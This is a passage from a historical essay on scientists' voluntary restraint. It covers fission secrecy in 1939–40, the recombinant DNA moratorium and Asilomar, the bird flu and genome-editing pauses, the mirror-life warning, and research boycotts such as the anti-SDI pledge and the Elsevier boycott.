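The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had reported the Washington group's work in February. Szilard answered that this work concerned neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, which he considered harmless, and asked again whether the French would delay publication. Joliot cabled that he thought they should publish now.

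The French refusal rested partly on a misunderstanding. Science Service, an American news agency, had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming the Washington result. Weart thinks it very likely that the French saw this report, which would have suggested that the secret was out and that Americans had the credit.

Members of the French team later recalled other reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. If others published first, his team might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed to them closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart suggests that they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

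In a stag hunt, where each laboratory would hold back only if it expected the others to, a letter from Bohr would have mattered. He had privately agreed to cooperate, so his letter could have been evidence that other laboratories would comply, whatever it added to the argument about danger. Szilard had no laboratory of his own and could offer little assurance about what other laboratories would do.

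Joliot gave a narrower explanation in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He said he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons, but that others were working on the question and the press had already explained how fission might release energy. He agreed with a pact in principle, provided it covered every laboratory capable of the work. He wrote that these were his only reasons. The later recollections may be more candid, since a scientist might well leave rivalry and funding out of a polite letter, but memory could also have reshaped them.

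Szilard wanted to keep fission research secret from German laboratories, but Joliot's condition, taken literally, included them. Better assurances about Columbia therefore could not have met that condition.

### How one refusal released the others

The American promises depended on what other countries did. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's Hungarian friends, had told the British physicist Paul Dirac that American scientists would cooperate but might lose out if scientists elsewhere published. After Joliot refused, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Szilard cabled Joliot that the Americans would now publish too. The American papers appeared on 15 April, and a week later *Nature* carried a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

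Szilard gives another reason for Pegram's decision. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, already knew the Columbia results. Rabi concluded that the secret had spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet. The scheme had no agreed list of members, so Rabi mistook this confidence for a leak.

Weart credits the second French paper with convincing many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. Officially supported research followed in both countries.

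In July Szilard told Joliot that physicists had not yet raised the really dangerous questions, and that it might later be possible to form a "second line of defense" by halting certain kinds of publication.

### Gregory Breit's committee and the journals

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept publishing almost as before. Szilard asked the new US government committee on uranium to organise secrecy. He suggested extra pay to compensate young physicists, who needed publications to make their names. In April 1940 an admiral attending one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists might censor themselves, but the government would do nothing.

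Szilard was by then trying to stop papers one at a time. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a uranium-graphite reactor and asked the editor to delay printing them. He also used the paper as leverage, planning to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

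In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission, later named plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold such work was under way. No such effort existed yet, but Turner asked the journal to delay publishing his paper.

Szilard could stop only the papers he heard about. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step towards plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. According to Weart, McMillan and Abelson had failed to see the connection with fission. Even a sincere promise to withhold dangerous results would not have stopped them, because they didn't know that theirs were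 dangerous.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile found a way to check papers before publication. As a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, he sat on a committee of its research council, where he proposed censorship. Henry Smyth's official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. The council set up a general committee on publications, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium.

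Under Breit's plan, journal editors sent papers that might need to be withheld to him or to the main committee. He usually circulated them to his subcommittee, which included Pegram and Wigner, and then told the editor whether to print them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Smyth stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary and congratulates American scientists on their "complete cooperation". He may have been generous, since he belonged to the wartime uranium project, but Weart also concludes that Breit achieved total censorship of American fission research within weeks. When Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium that December, they still submitted letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review in *Inference*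 of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

### What had changed in a year

The war made physicists more willing to accept secrecy. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt they were "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing the remains of the French army. Yet Europe had been at war since September 1939 without much effect on American journals, so the outbreak of war alone cannot explain the change. The fall of France and Breit's letters came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

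The request also came from a more respected source. Breit could write to editors as the chairman of a national body's subcommittee, whereas Szilard had approached people through friends. In Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled that his proposal came out of long discussions with Szilard and Wigner, but that he left Szilard out of the group he consulted because some people were prejudiced against Szilard. Authors accepted Breit's offer of delayed printing with a record of who was first, although the French had not accepted a similar offer from Weisskopf.

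The third and probably most important change was that physicists no longer needed Joliot, in Paris, to agree. Tate had joined the 1939 scheme too, but he could not stop Joliot from publishing in *Nature*. By June 1940 the British and French were already withholding their own work, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. Breit needed the cooperation of a few editors, who could stop a paper before publication even if its authors had never heard of the scheme or had not seen the danger.

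This checkpoint covered only what physicists tried to publish. It could not show what they were doing in their laboratories, but it didn't need to, because nobody had asked them to stop their research. It also had an effect that any foreign subscriber to the *Physical Review* could have noticed. A wartime item in TIME reported that the journal had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

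### Graphite and the German programme

The best-known claim that this secrecy worked concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had decided in favour of publication a year earlier, also asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did.

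In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons travelled through graphite before being absorbed. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, gives his result as about 35 centimetres and the correct value as about 50. The Germans gave up on graphite as a moderator and came to depend on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted. Weart argues that publishing the American figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

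Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the idea that Bothe's mistake deprived Germany of a usable material. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe's graphite had an absorption value of 7.7 millibarns (a unit for the likelihood of a nuclear reaction), compared with 4.1 for the best American graphite and 3.2 for pure carbon. The impurities in the German graphite therefore absorbed about five times as much as those in the American graphite.

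The main cause was boron. Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning a sample and measuring the ash, but some boron escapes during burning, so he blamed the carbon. Scientists did not fully understand how the boron escapes until the 1950s. Heating graphite to higher temperatures removed other impurities but not the boron. American manufacturers could use an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, but German imports of American coke had ended in January 1940.

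The American figure would still have been a useful clue that impurities caused Bothe's problem. But in 1939 Werner Heisenberg had already predicted a value close to that of pure carbon, and Wilhelm Hanle found boron in the German graphite a few months after Bothe's experiment. Even with the American figure, German physicists would have needed a purer source of coke. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* (2025), a journal's summary of the same research, adds that Fermi also got discouraging results in January 1941, before the Americans found the low-boron coke later that year. The strong version of the graphite claim therefore looks doubtful.

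Katja Grace reached a similarly cautious view in a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which notes that nobody had separately checked her conclusions, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. They may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Grace also concludes that Joliot's decision to publish in 1939 caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. If she is right, that decision may have affected events more than all the papers withheld in 1940, although news of fission was already public and some of those programmes might have begun soon anyway.

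## Moratoria called by biologists, from recombinant DNA to mirror life

The physicists who kept quiet about fission in 1940 continued their research. In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment, which was harder than keeping quiet. Laboratories seem to have complied for seven months, until a conference replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules. Biologists have since made similar appeals over bird flu, the editing of human embryos and hypothetical organisms called mirror bacteria, with mixed results.

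### How Paul Berg came to write the letter

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it every time the cell divides, which gives them enough of a single gene to study.

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to do this with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later, after talking to colleagues. Mertz also played a part by telling Berg that she would not go on with the project, as Yi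 (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Berg kept a related experiment that, in Cobb's view, was the one that really interested him, and it later helped him win a Nobel Prize.

By 1973 the technique had become much easier. At a conference on nucleic acids that June, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different sources stick together. Two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The participants took about half an hour on the last morning to vote for a letter to the US National Academy of Sciences, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the later fight over regulation, so he was not a neutral historian.

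Singer and Soll (1973) asked the Academy for a committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary". They did not ask anyone to stop. Singer suggested that Berg lead the committee, and the Academy's president appointed him.

Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. They planned a conference for the following February, but realised that some laboratories would do the experiments they feared before then. Stanley Cohen of Stanford had a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, that could carry foreign genes into *E. coli*. Some of the scientists asking for plasmids wanted to try the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, and Time's *Doomsday* quotes Berg as "really shocked" by this. Norton Zinder, one of the six, said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do such experiments.

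### What the letter asked

The result appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974, and in *Nature*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have. It included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
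- **Type 2** would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself, such as a bacterial plasmid.

The signatories asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" a broader class of experiments, those joining animal DNA to the DNA of bacteria or their viruses. Other research could continue. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen.

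The letter called for a moratorium with no end date, to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. But it also called for the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and for an international meeting "early in the coming year". A laboratory that stopped in July therefore knew roughly when its colleagues would reconsider the moratorium and what they would need to have learned by then.

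The moratorium's scope was narrow and fairly clear, but a printing error dropped a word from the version in *Nature*. As a result, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on bacterial epidemics, concluded that it banned research he had done for years. He immediately wrote back that he wished the Americans had been less pompous.

Many of the people whose cooperation mattered had heard the proposal before it was published. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), a history of the European response, reports that Daniel Nathans, one of the signatories, presented it in May 1974 at a workshop in Ghent, where the audience generally agreed. It also describes David Baltimore's presentation soon afterwards at Cold Spring Harbor. Biologists at these meetings could see how their competitors reacted, which no one could have learned from Szilard's private letter to Joliot.

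### The evidence that laboratories complied

The moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) and *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) use the same phrase. These sources are hardly independent, since the phrase goes back at least to two of the organisers. Nobody inspected laboratories to check whether it was true.

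The response of Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, is more persuasive evidence than a general statement that everyone complied. He was doing Type 1 experiments when the letter appeared. A month later he sent the signatories a 16-page memorandum promising to stop them and not to start any of Type 2, and he distributed hundreds of copies to molecular biologists around the world. He disagreed with parts of the letter and wanted some restrictions to be tighter.

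Cohen had also set his own conditions on the use of his plasmid, which for almost a year was the only one that researchers had shown to be suitable for copying foreign DNA in *E. coli*. In *Self-Regulation re* (1974), a memo that he evidently wrote a month after the letter, he explains that he sent the plasmid only to scientists who agreed not to use it to put DNA from cancer viruses or human disease viruses into bacteria, not to create new combinations of antibiotic resistance, and not to pass it on. He knew of no violation, although he had no means of enforcing the agreement once he had posted the plasmid. He also had a reason to present the story favourably, because he wanted the memo's recipient to use it in England as an argument against outside regulation. But he did control an essential material and could refuse to send it.

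The way scientists earn credit probably helped as well. As Fredrickson explains, biologists must publish the evidence for a discovery to get credit for it. Someone who secretly did a forbidden experiment could learn from it and prepare a follow-up, but could not claim credit for it without admitting to breaking the moratorium.

Compliance is more impressive given how suspicious some Europeans were. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled a colleague's complaint that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop", because they had obtained the first interesting results, would probably go on exploring them, and were telling everyone else to wait. From Zürich, the letter could easily have looked like an attempt by the leaders to protect their lead, since two of its signers, Boyer and Cohen, had already combined resistance to two antibiotics in one plasmid.

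Berg dealt with this partly by sharing control of the next steps. In September 1974 he visited Cambridge and discussed European participation in the planned meeting. He then invited the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner onto the organising committee, writing that he "desperately" needed members from Europe. Britain had set up its own expert committee, under Eric Ashby, the day after the letter appeared in *Science*.

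### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Baltimore told them on the first morning that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Agreement looked unlikely on the second day. A working group on plasmids proposed elaborate restrictions, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, demanded that the moratorium end without any such restrictions. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Watson's demand is some indirect evidence that biologists were following the moratorium, because people do not usually argue for lifting a rule that they and their colleagues are ignoring.

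The scientists had talked mainly about physical containment, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, until Brenner urged them to use bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside a laboratory. A group of specialists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus on paper by morning. A biologist who wanted to restart could now work on making the experiment safer instead of arguing that it was already safe.

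On the third evening, a panel of lawyers gave the scientists another reason to agree. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how courts might hold them liable for accidents and suggested that the US secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. According to Fredrickson, the scientists left the session determined to show the world that they could finish what they had begun. The organisers spent the night writing a statement.

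The next morning an overwhelming majority voted for Brenner's wording, which said that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". When Berg asked for objections to the whole provisional statement, only four or five people raised their hands. Two of them, Watson and Cohen, had signed the original letter.

Berg may have been surprised to get that far, since he had admitted on the first day that the organisers had no experience of how to reach a decision. The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), replaced most of the moratorium with a rule that containment should match the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with air locks, and required weakened organisms for riskier experiments. It also kept part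 of the moratorium. Scientists should still not copy DNA from highly dangerous organisms or genes for toxins, and should not grow more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

An NIH advisory committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976, and by then restraint was no longer purely voluntary for researchers who wanted NIH money. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

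### Why the moratorium held

The respect that Berg and his co-signatories enjoyed does not explain much by itself, because they had help that most public appeals lack.

Few groups could do the experiments in 1974, and most of them knew each other. The letter refers to "several groups" that were planning such work. The United States had far more molecular biologists than any other country, and NIH paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA projects there. NIH had no rule against the experiments at the time, but panels of fellow scientists decided who got its grants, so a researcher who ignored the letter would soon be asking some of its supporters for money. These ties help explain the "very substantial peer group pressures" after publication that Cohen's memo mentions.

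The signatories, several of whom led the field, also agreed to defer the experiments themselves and asked others to join them. This resembles the costly signals described earlier, though they gave up little. Stopping meant losing about seven months on some projects and nothing on others, and it did not mean losing a business. The scheduled meeting also made it unlikely that a short delay would become permanent.

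Commercial interests were nevertheless already involved. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Stanford claimed that a patent would help it control the technology safely. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and points out that researchers at UCSF broke the new containment rules in the race to copy the gene for insulin. They broke binding rules when a product was within reach, whereas the earlier voluntary moratorium apparently held at a time when no product was close. One violation is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the moratorium held largely because the stakes in 1974 were low.

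### The criticisms of Asilomar

The most common complaint is that the scientists discussed only laboratory safety and left out gene therapy, the effects of big business on universities, and biological weapons. In an open letter to the conference, the activist group Science for the People said molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone" and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

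Berg and Singer reply that they deliberately limited the agenda because time was short and applications such as gene therapy were too speculative and too far off. This is reasonable for gene therapy, which was years away, but weaker for business, since Stanford had filed its patent three months earlier and Berg knew of the effort. On weapons, Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained the threat, was absent. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into effect a month after Asilomar. That gave the organisers some excuse for leaving the subject to governments, although the Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly ran a large weapons programme anyway.

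Critics also say that the scientists were trying to avoid legislation. *Trust in Science*, an analysis of later appeals about gene editing, quotes Berg as writing that researchers feared "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Berg does not really deny the motive. In his 2004 essay he says that participants had a stake in not leaving the rules "to be set by others", and he counts the absence of restrictive national laws as a success. He also argues that scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work.

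Fear of a law gave each biologist a reason to care whether the others complied with the moratorium, since one scandal could have brought restrictions on all of them. That fear may have made the moratorium more reliable as well as more self-interested. Five years of hearings, local disputes and draft bills still followed Asilomar. Congress passed none of the bills because its members were too divided, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

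Others, like Watson, objected because they thought the danger was imaginary. They seem to have been right. Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of experiments by 1995 without any documented harm to public health. NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978, and the high-security facility that the European laboratory in Heidelberg had built was soon obsolete. So the moratorium probably prevented no disaster, but nobody could have known this in 1974, and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for finding out more. Asilomar is evidence that scientists can agree to stop and then agree to restart, but not that such a stop would contain a real danger.

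Berg doubted that the model would work for later controversies. He thought that by 2004 economic interests and clashes of moral values had become too strong, and opposing camps had already become entrenched. In 1974 the scientists acted before an organised opposition existed.

### The pause on bird flu research, 2012–2013

The next prominent case resembled Berg's. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Many scientists feared an accident or misuse, and a US advisory board asked journals to leave out key details.

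On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in *Nature* and *Science* that they would pause for 60 days research that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They said governments and other organisations needed time to discuss it. Once again the pledge came from the people best able to do the work, and no breach became public.

The pause was meant to last sixty days, but experts at a World Health Organization meeting that February favoured a longer one, and the researchers did not declare it over until January 2013. Even then, they said that laboratories should wait if their government or funder had not yet settled its rules. This applied to laboratories in the United States and to those elsewhere with American funding. The US government published criteria for funding such experiments a month later.

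The signatories gave up less than the length of the pause suggests. Both teams already had their main results, and they published them in full during the pause after the advisory board changed its mind about withholding the details. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June. The pause delayed further experiments but did not keep the most disputed findings from spreading.

It did not settle the argument about the research either. In October 2014, after several accidents at its laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments of this general kind on influenza and two other respiratory viruses, and did not lift the pause for three years. Officials could impose this pause without the researchers' agreement because they controlled the funding.

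### Calls to stop heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it much more feasible after 2012.

Two groups called for restraint within a week of each other in March 2015. Edward Lanphier, who ran a gene-editing company, and four colleagues wrote in *Nature* that scientists should agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells at all. In *Science*, Baltimore, Berg, the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and others strongly discouraged any attempt to produce a gene-edited child but left room for laboratory research. *Trust in Science* describes how veterans of the 1975 Asilomar conference presented it as the origin of the new discussion.

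The difference between the two requests mattered almost immediately. In April a Chinese team published an experiment on embryos that could not have developed into babies. Lanphier's group had opposed such research, while Baltimore's group had objected only to clinical use. An international summit that December took a position closer to Baltimore's, concluding that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. In 2017 the US National Academies added that clinical trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. Each statement was defensible, but each was slightly easier than the last for someone seeking permission to read as granting it.

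In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had worked largely in secret, although several American scientists knew something of his plans and did not raise the alarm publicly. Most of his peers condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

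He wanted recognition and had to go public to get it, as a biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have. But his work was discovered only after the births, too late to prevent them. He also needed far less from the leaders of his field than Cohen's correspondents had, because the tools were cheap, the skills were common in fertility clinics, and no single person controlled an essential material.

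In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on the clinical use of heritable genome editing, this time addressing governments. Each country would promise to allow no births of gene-edited children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit them only if it gave public notice and weighed the case openly. Governments never adopted the plan as a group, though many already had laws against the practice. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

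Companies entered the field openly in 2025. Preventive, in San Francisco, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe, and Manhattan Genomics began work in New York. Both said they would start with laboratory research, so neither had done what the 2019 appeal opposed. In May 2025, three scientific and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium on clinical use.

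These companies are harder to persuade than Berg's colleagues were because they do not depend on public grants. Congress has long prohibited federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so NIH has no money to withhold from them. The ban pushed the work to private investors, who do not sit on review panels with the people calling for restraint. In America, the rule about the regulator is the main barrier to a company creating a gene-edited child, and a company could try to avoid it by working in another country.

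### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can take one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They warned that such an organism might escape the defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences evolved to recognise ordinary molecules.

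The signatories included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts. They did not oppose research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may make useful drugs. Unlike Berg's letter, theirs did not set a meeting at which the moratorium might end.

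This appeal came much earlier in its technology's development than the others had. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so hardly anyone had a result to publish, a patent to file or investors to satisfy. That made it easy to agree. Nobody has yet had to give up much to comply, and the absence of any mirror bacterium by late 2026 is almost no evidence of whether the warning works.

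In 2025, scientists disagreed about which kinds of preliminary research should stop, in addition to the making of mirror bacteria itself. They met to discuss this in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. Some of the tools that would bring a mirror cell closer would also make mirror-image drugs easier to produce. A chemist who wants those tools would be set back now if work on them stopped, and can reasonably say that they never planned to make a mirror bacterium.

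## Boycotts by researchers: missile defence, journals and autonomous weapons

When Berg and his colleagues put off their experiments in 1974, the experiments stopped, because few other people could do them. A boycott is less direct, because researchers refuse to work for or deal with an organisation that intends to carry on, and their refusal matters only if the organisation needs them. Between 1985 and 2018, researchers organised boycotts of an American missile defence programme, a large publisher, a new journal and a Korean university, all with the support of eminent scientists. Only the university gave the organisers what they asked for, which was a promise.

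### The pledge against Star Wars research

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield that would protect the United States from nuclear missiles. The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which opponents nicknamed Star Wars. In the spring of 1985 its office for basic research began recruiting university scientists, and it described their response as "immediate and overwhelming". This helped the programme politically, because Congress was more likely to fund research that leading universities wanted to join.

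David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, had started a campaign that May against taking the money, according to Physics Today. They soon circulated a petition among the faculty. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two. Signatories pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), they also argued that researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to the programme just as it was seeking support in Congress. Wright and Gronlund had little authority of their own, but Steven Weinberg and other famous physicists signed.

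By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Kogut said that 57 per cent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois had signed, and a 1985 newspaper report, *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, gave the figure for Princeton as 42 of 56.

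These departmental counts were probably more persuasive than the total of 6,500 signatures, which did not show how many people had declined to sign. A physicist at Illinois knew that nearly three quarters of the department had refused the money, and that anyone who took it would stand out.

Still, the programme does not seem to have run short of researchers. Its spokesman told reporters that universities had sent in 3,000 unsolicited proposals in early 1986 and that the office could pay for only a tenth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. If so, more than nine tenths of the applicants would have had to withdraw before any of the money went unspent. The office had an obvious interest in quoting a large number, and a count of proposals doesn't show how good they were. But Gronlund herself conceded that "there are lots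 of people still willing to work on it".

Many of those people were engineers. James Ionson, who ran the basic research office, said that most signatories worked in fields that had nothing to do with SDI. He was not neutral, but evidence from Cornell partly supports him. Cornell's head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one Cornell engineer, J.R. Shealy, used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals. The grant could be valuable to him even if the shield never worked.

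Scientists at government and industrial laboratories, many of which were deeply involved in SDI, had less freedom to refuse. They usually could not choose who paid for their research, so signing a pledge might have forced them to resign. They wrote a separate letter in which they asked Congress to limit the programme to exploratory research but did not promise to refuse anything. The letter had more than 2,000 signatures by October 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*.

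Physicists who disliked SDI did not necessarily object to research on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was critical of SDI, commissioned a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent. Someone who wants to stop a project can't assume that everyone who opposes it will refuse to work on it.

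Signing could hurt researchers who needed defence money. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that he was not particularly interested in funding outspoken critics of the department's aims, even for basic research. His remark gave physicists a reason to keep their names off a public list, but also made the signatures of those with Pentagon grants more convincing. A theorist with no use for SDI money risked very little by signing.

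The pledge also put pressure on colleagues who wanted to take part in SDI. Jack Ruina, who was himself deeply concerned about SDI's goals, objected to this pressure in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*. The organisers could not easily have avoided it, because a public pledge influences people who have not signed partly by letting their colleagues see that they haven't.

Kogut hoped that slowing the programme's growth would give Congress time to reconsider it. He later claimed in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. He may be right that nearly 7,000 signatures, including 21 from Nobel laureates, made it harder to say that scientists supported SDI. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, but cost, technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War could explain that without the pledge.

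### Timothy Gowers and the Cost of Knowledge

The boycott of Elsevier is the clearest case of one trusted person starting a pledge. Elsevier, a Dutch publisher, owns more than 2,000 journals, including *Cell* and *The Lancet*. Academics write the articles for these journals and check each other's work, and their universities pay to read them. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, had won the Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics. He had long avoided publishing with Elsevier.

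On 21 January 2012 Gowers announced and explained his boycott in a blog post, *Elsevier my part in its downfall* (2012). He asked why the editors of Elsevier's journals did not leave together, as the editors of one mathematics journal had, and guessed that too few of them cared enough to endure a slow and unpleasant process. He therefore appealed to authors instead. He admitted that he had once submitted a paper to an Elsevier journal and had learned who owned it only days before the post. He listed the company's mathematics journals so that his readers would not have the same excuse.

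Tyler Neylon, another mathematician, then set up a website called The Cost of Knowledge, where researchers could declare that they would not support any Elsevier journal "unless they radically change how they operate", as quoted in Opening Science's *The Cost of Knowledge*. They could refuse to publish, referee or do editorial work. More than 2,700 people signed within about two weeks, according to *The Economist*'s *The price of information*, and the total eventually reached nearly 16,000.

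Gowers's complaints about Elsevier were already widely known among scientists, according to Nielsen, who wrote soon afterwards. Gowers's private boycott had not led others to act because they did not know about it. His blog post gave them an occasion to act and a place to find each other, and it soon drew more than 120 comments. His fame presumably helped too, since readers could expect thousands of other mathematicians to hear about the post.

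Boycotting was easier for him than for others, because a Fields medallist doesn't need a paper in any particular journal to keep a job. In *The end of greedy publishers is near*, the Grigorieff Lab called the boycott "wonderful news" and said everyone should join, but admitted that a total boycott might be difficult for the lab because Elsevier published the lab's main journal.

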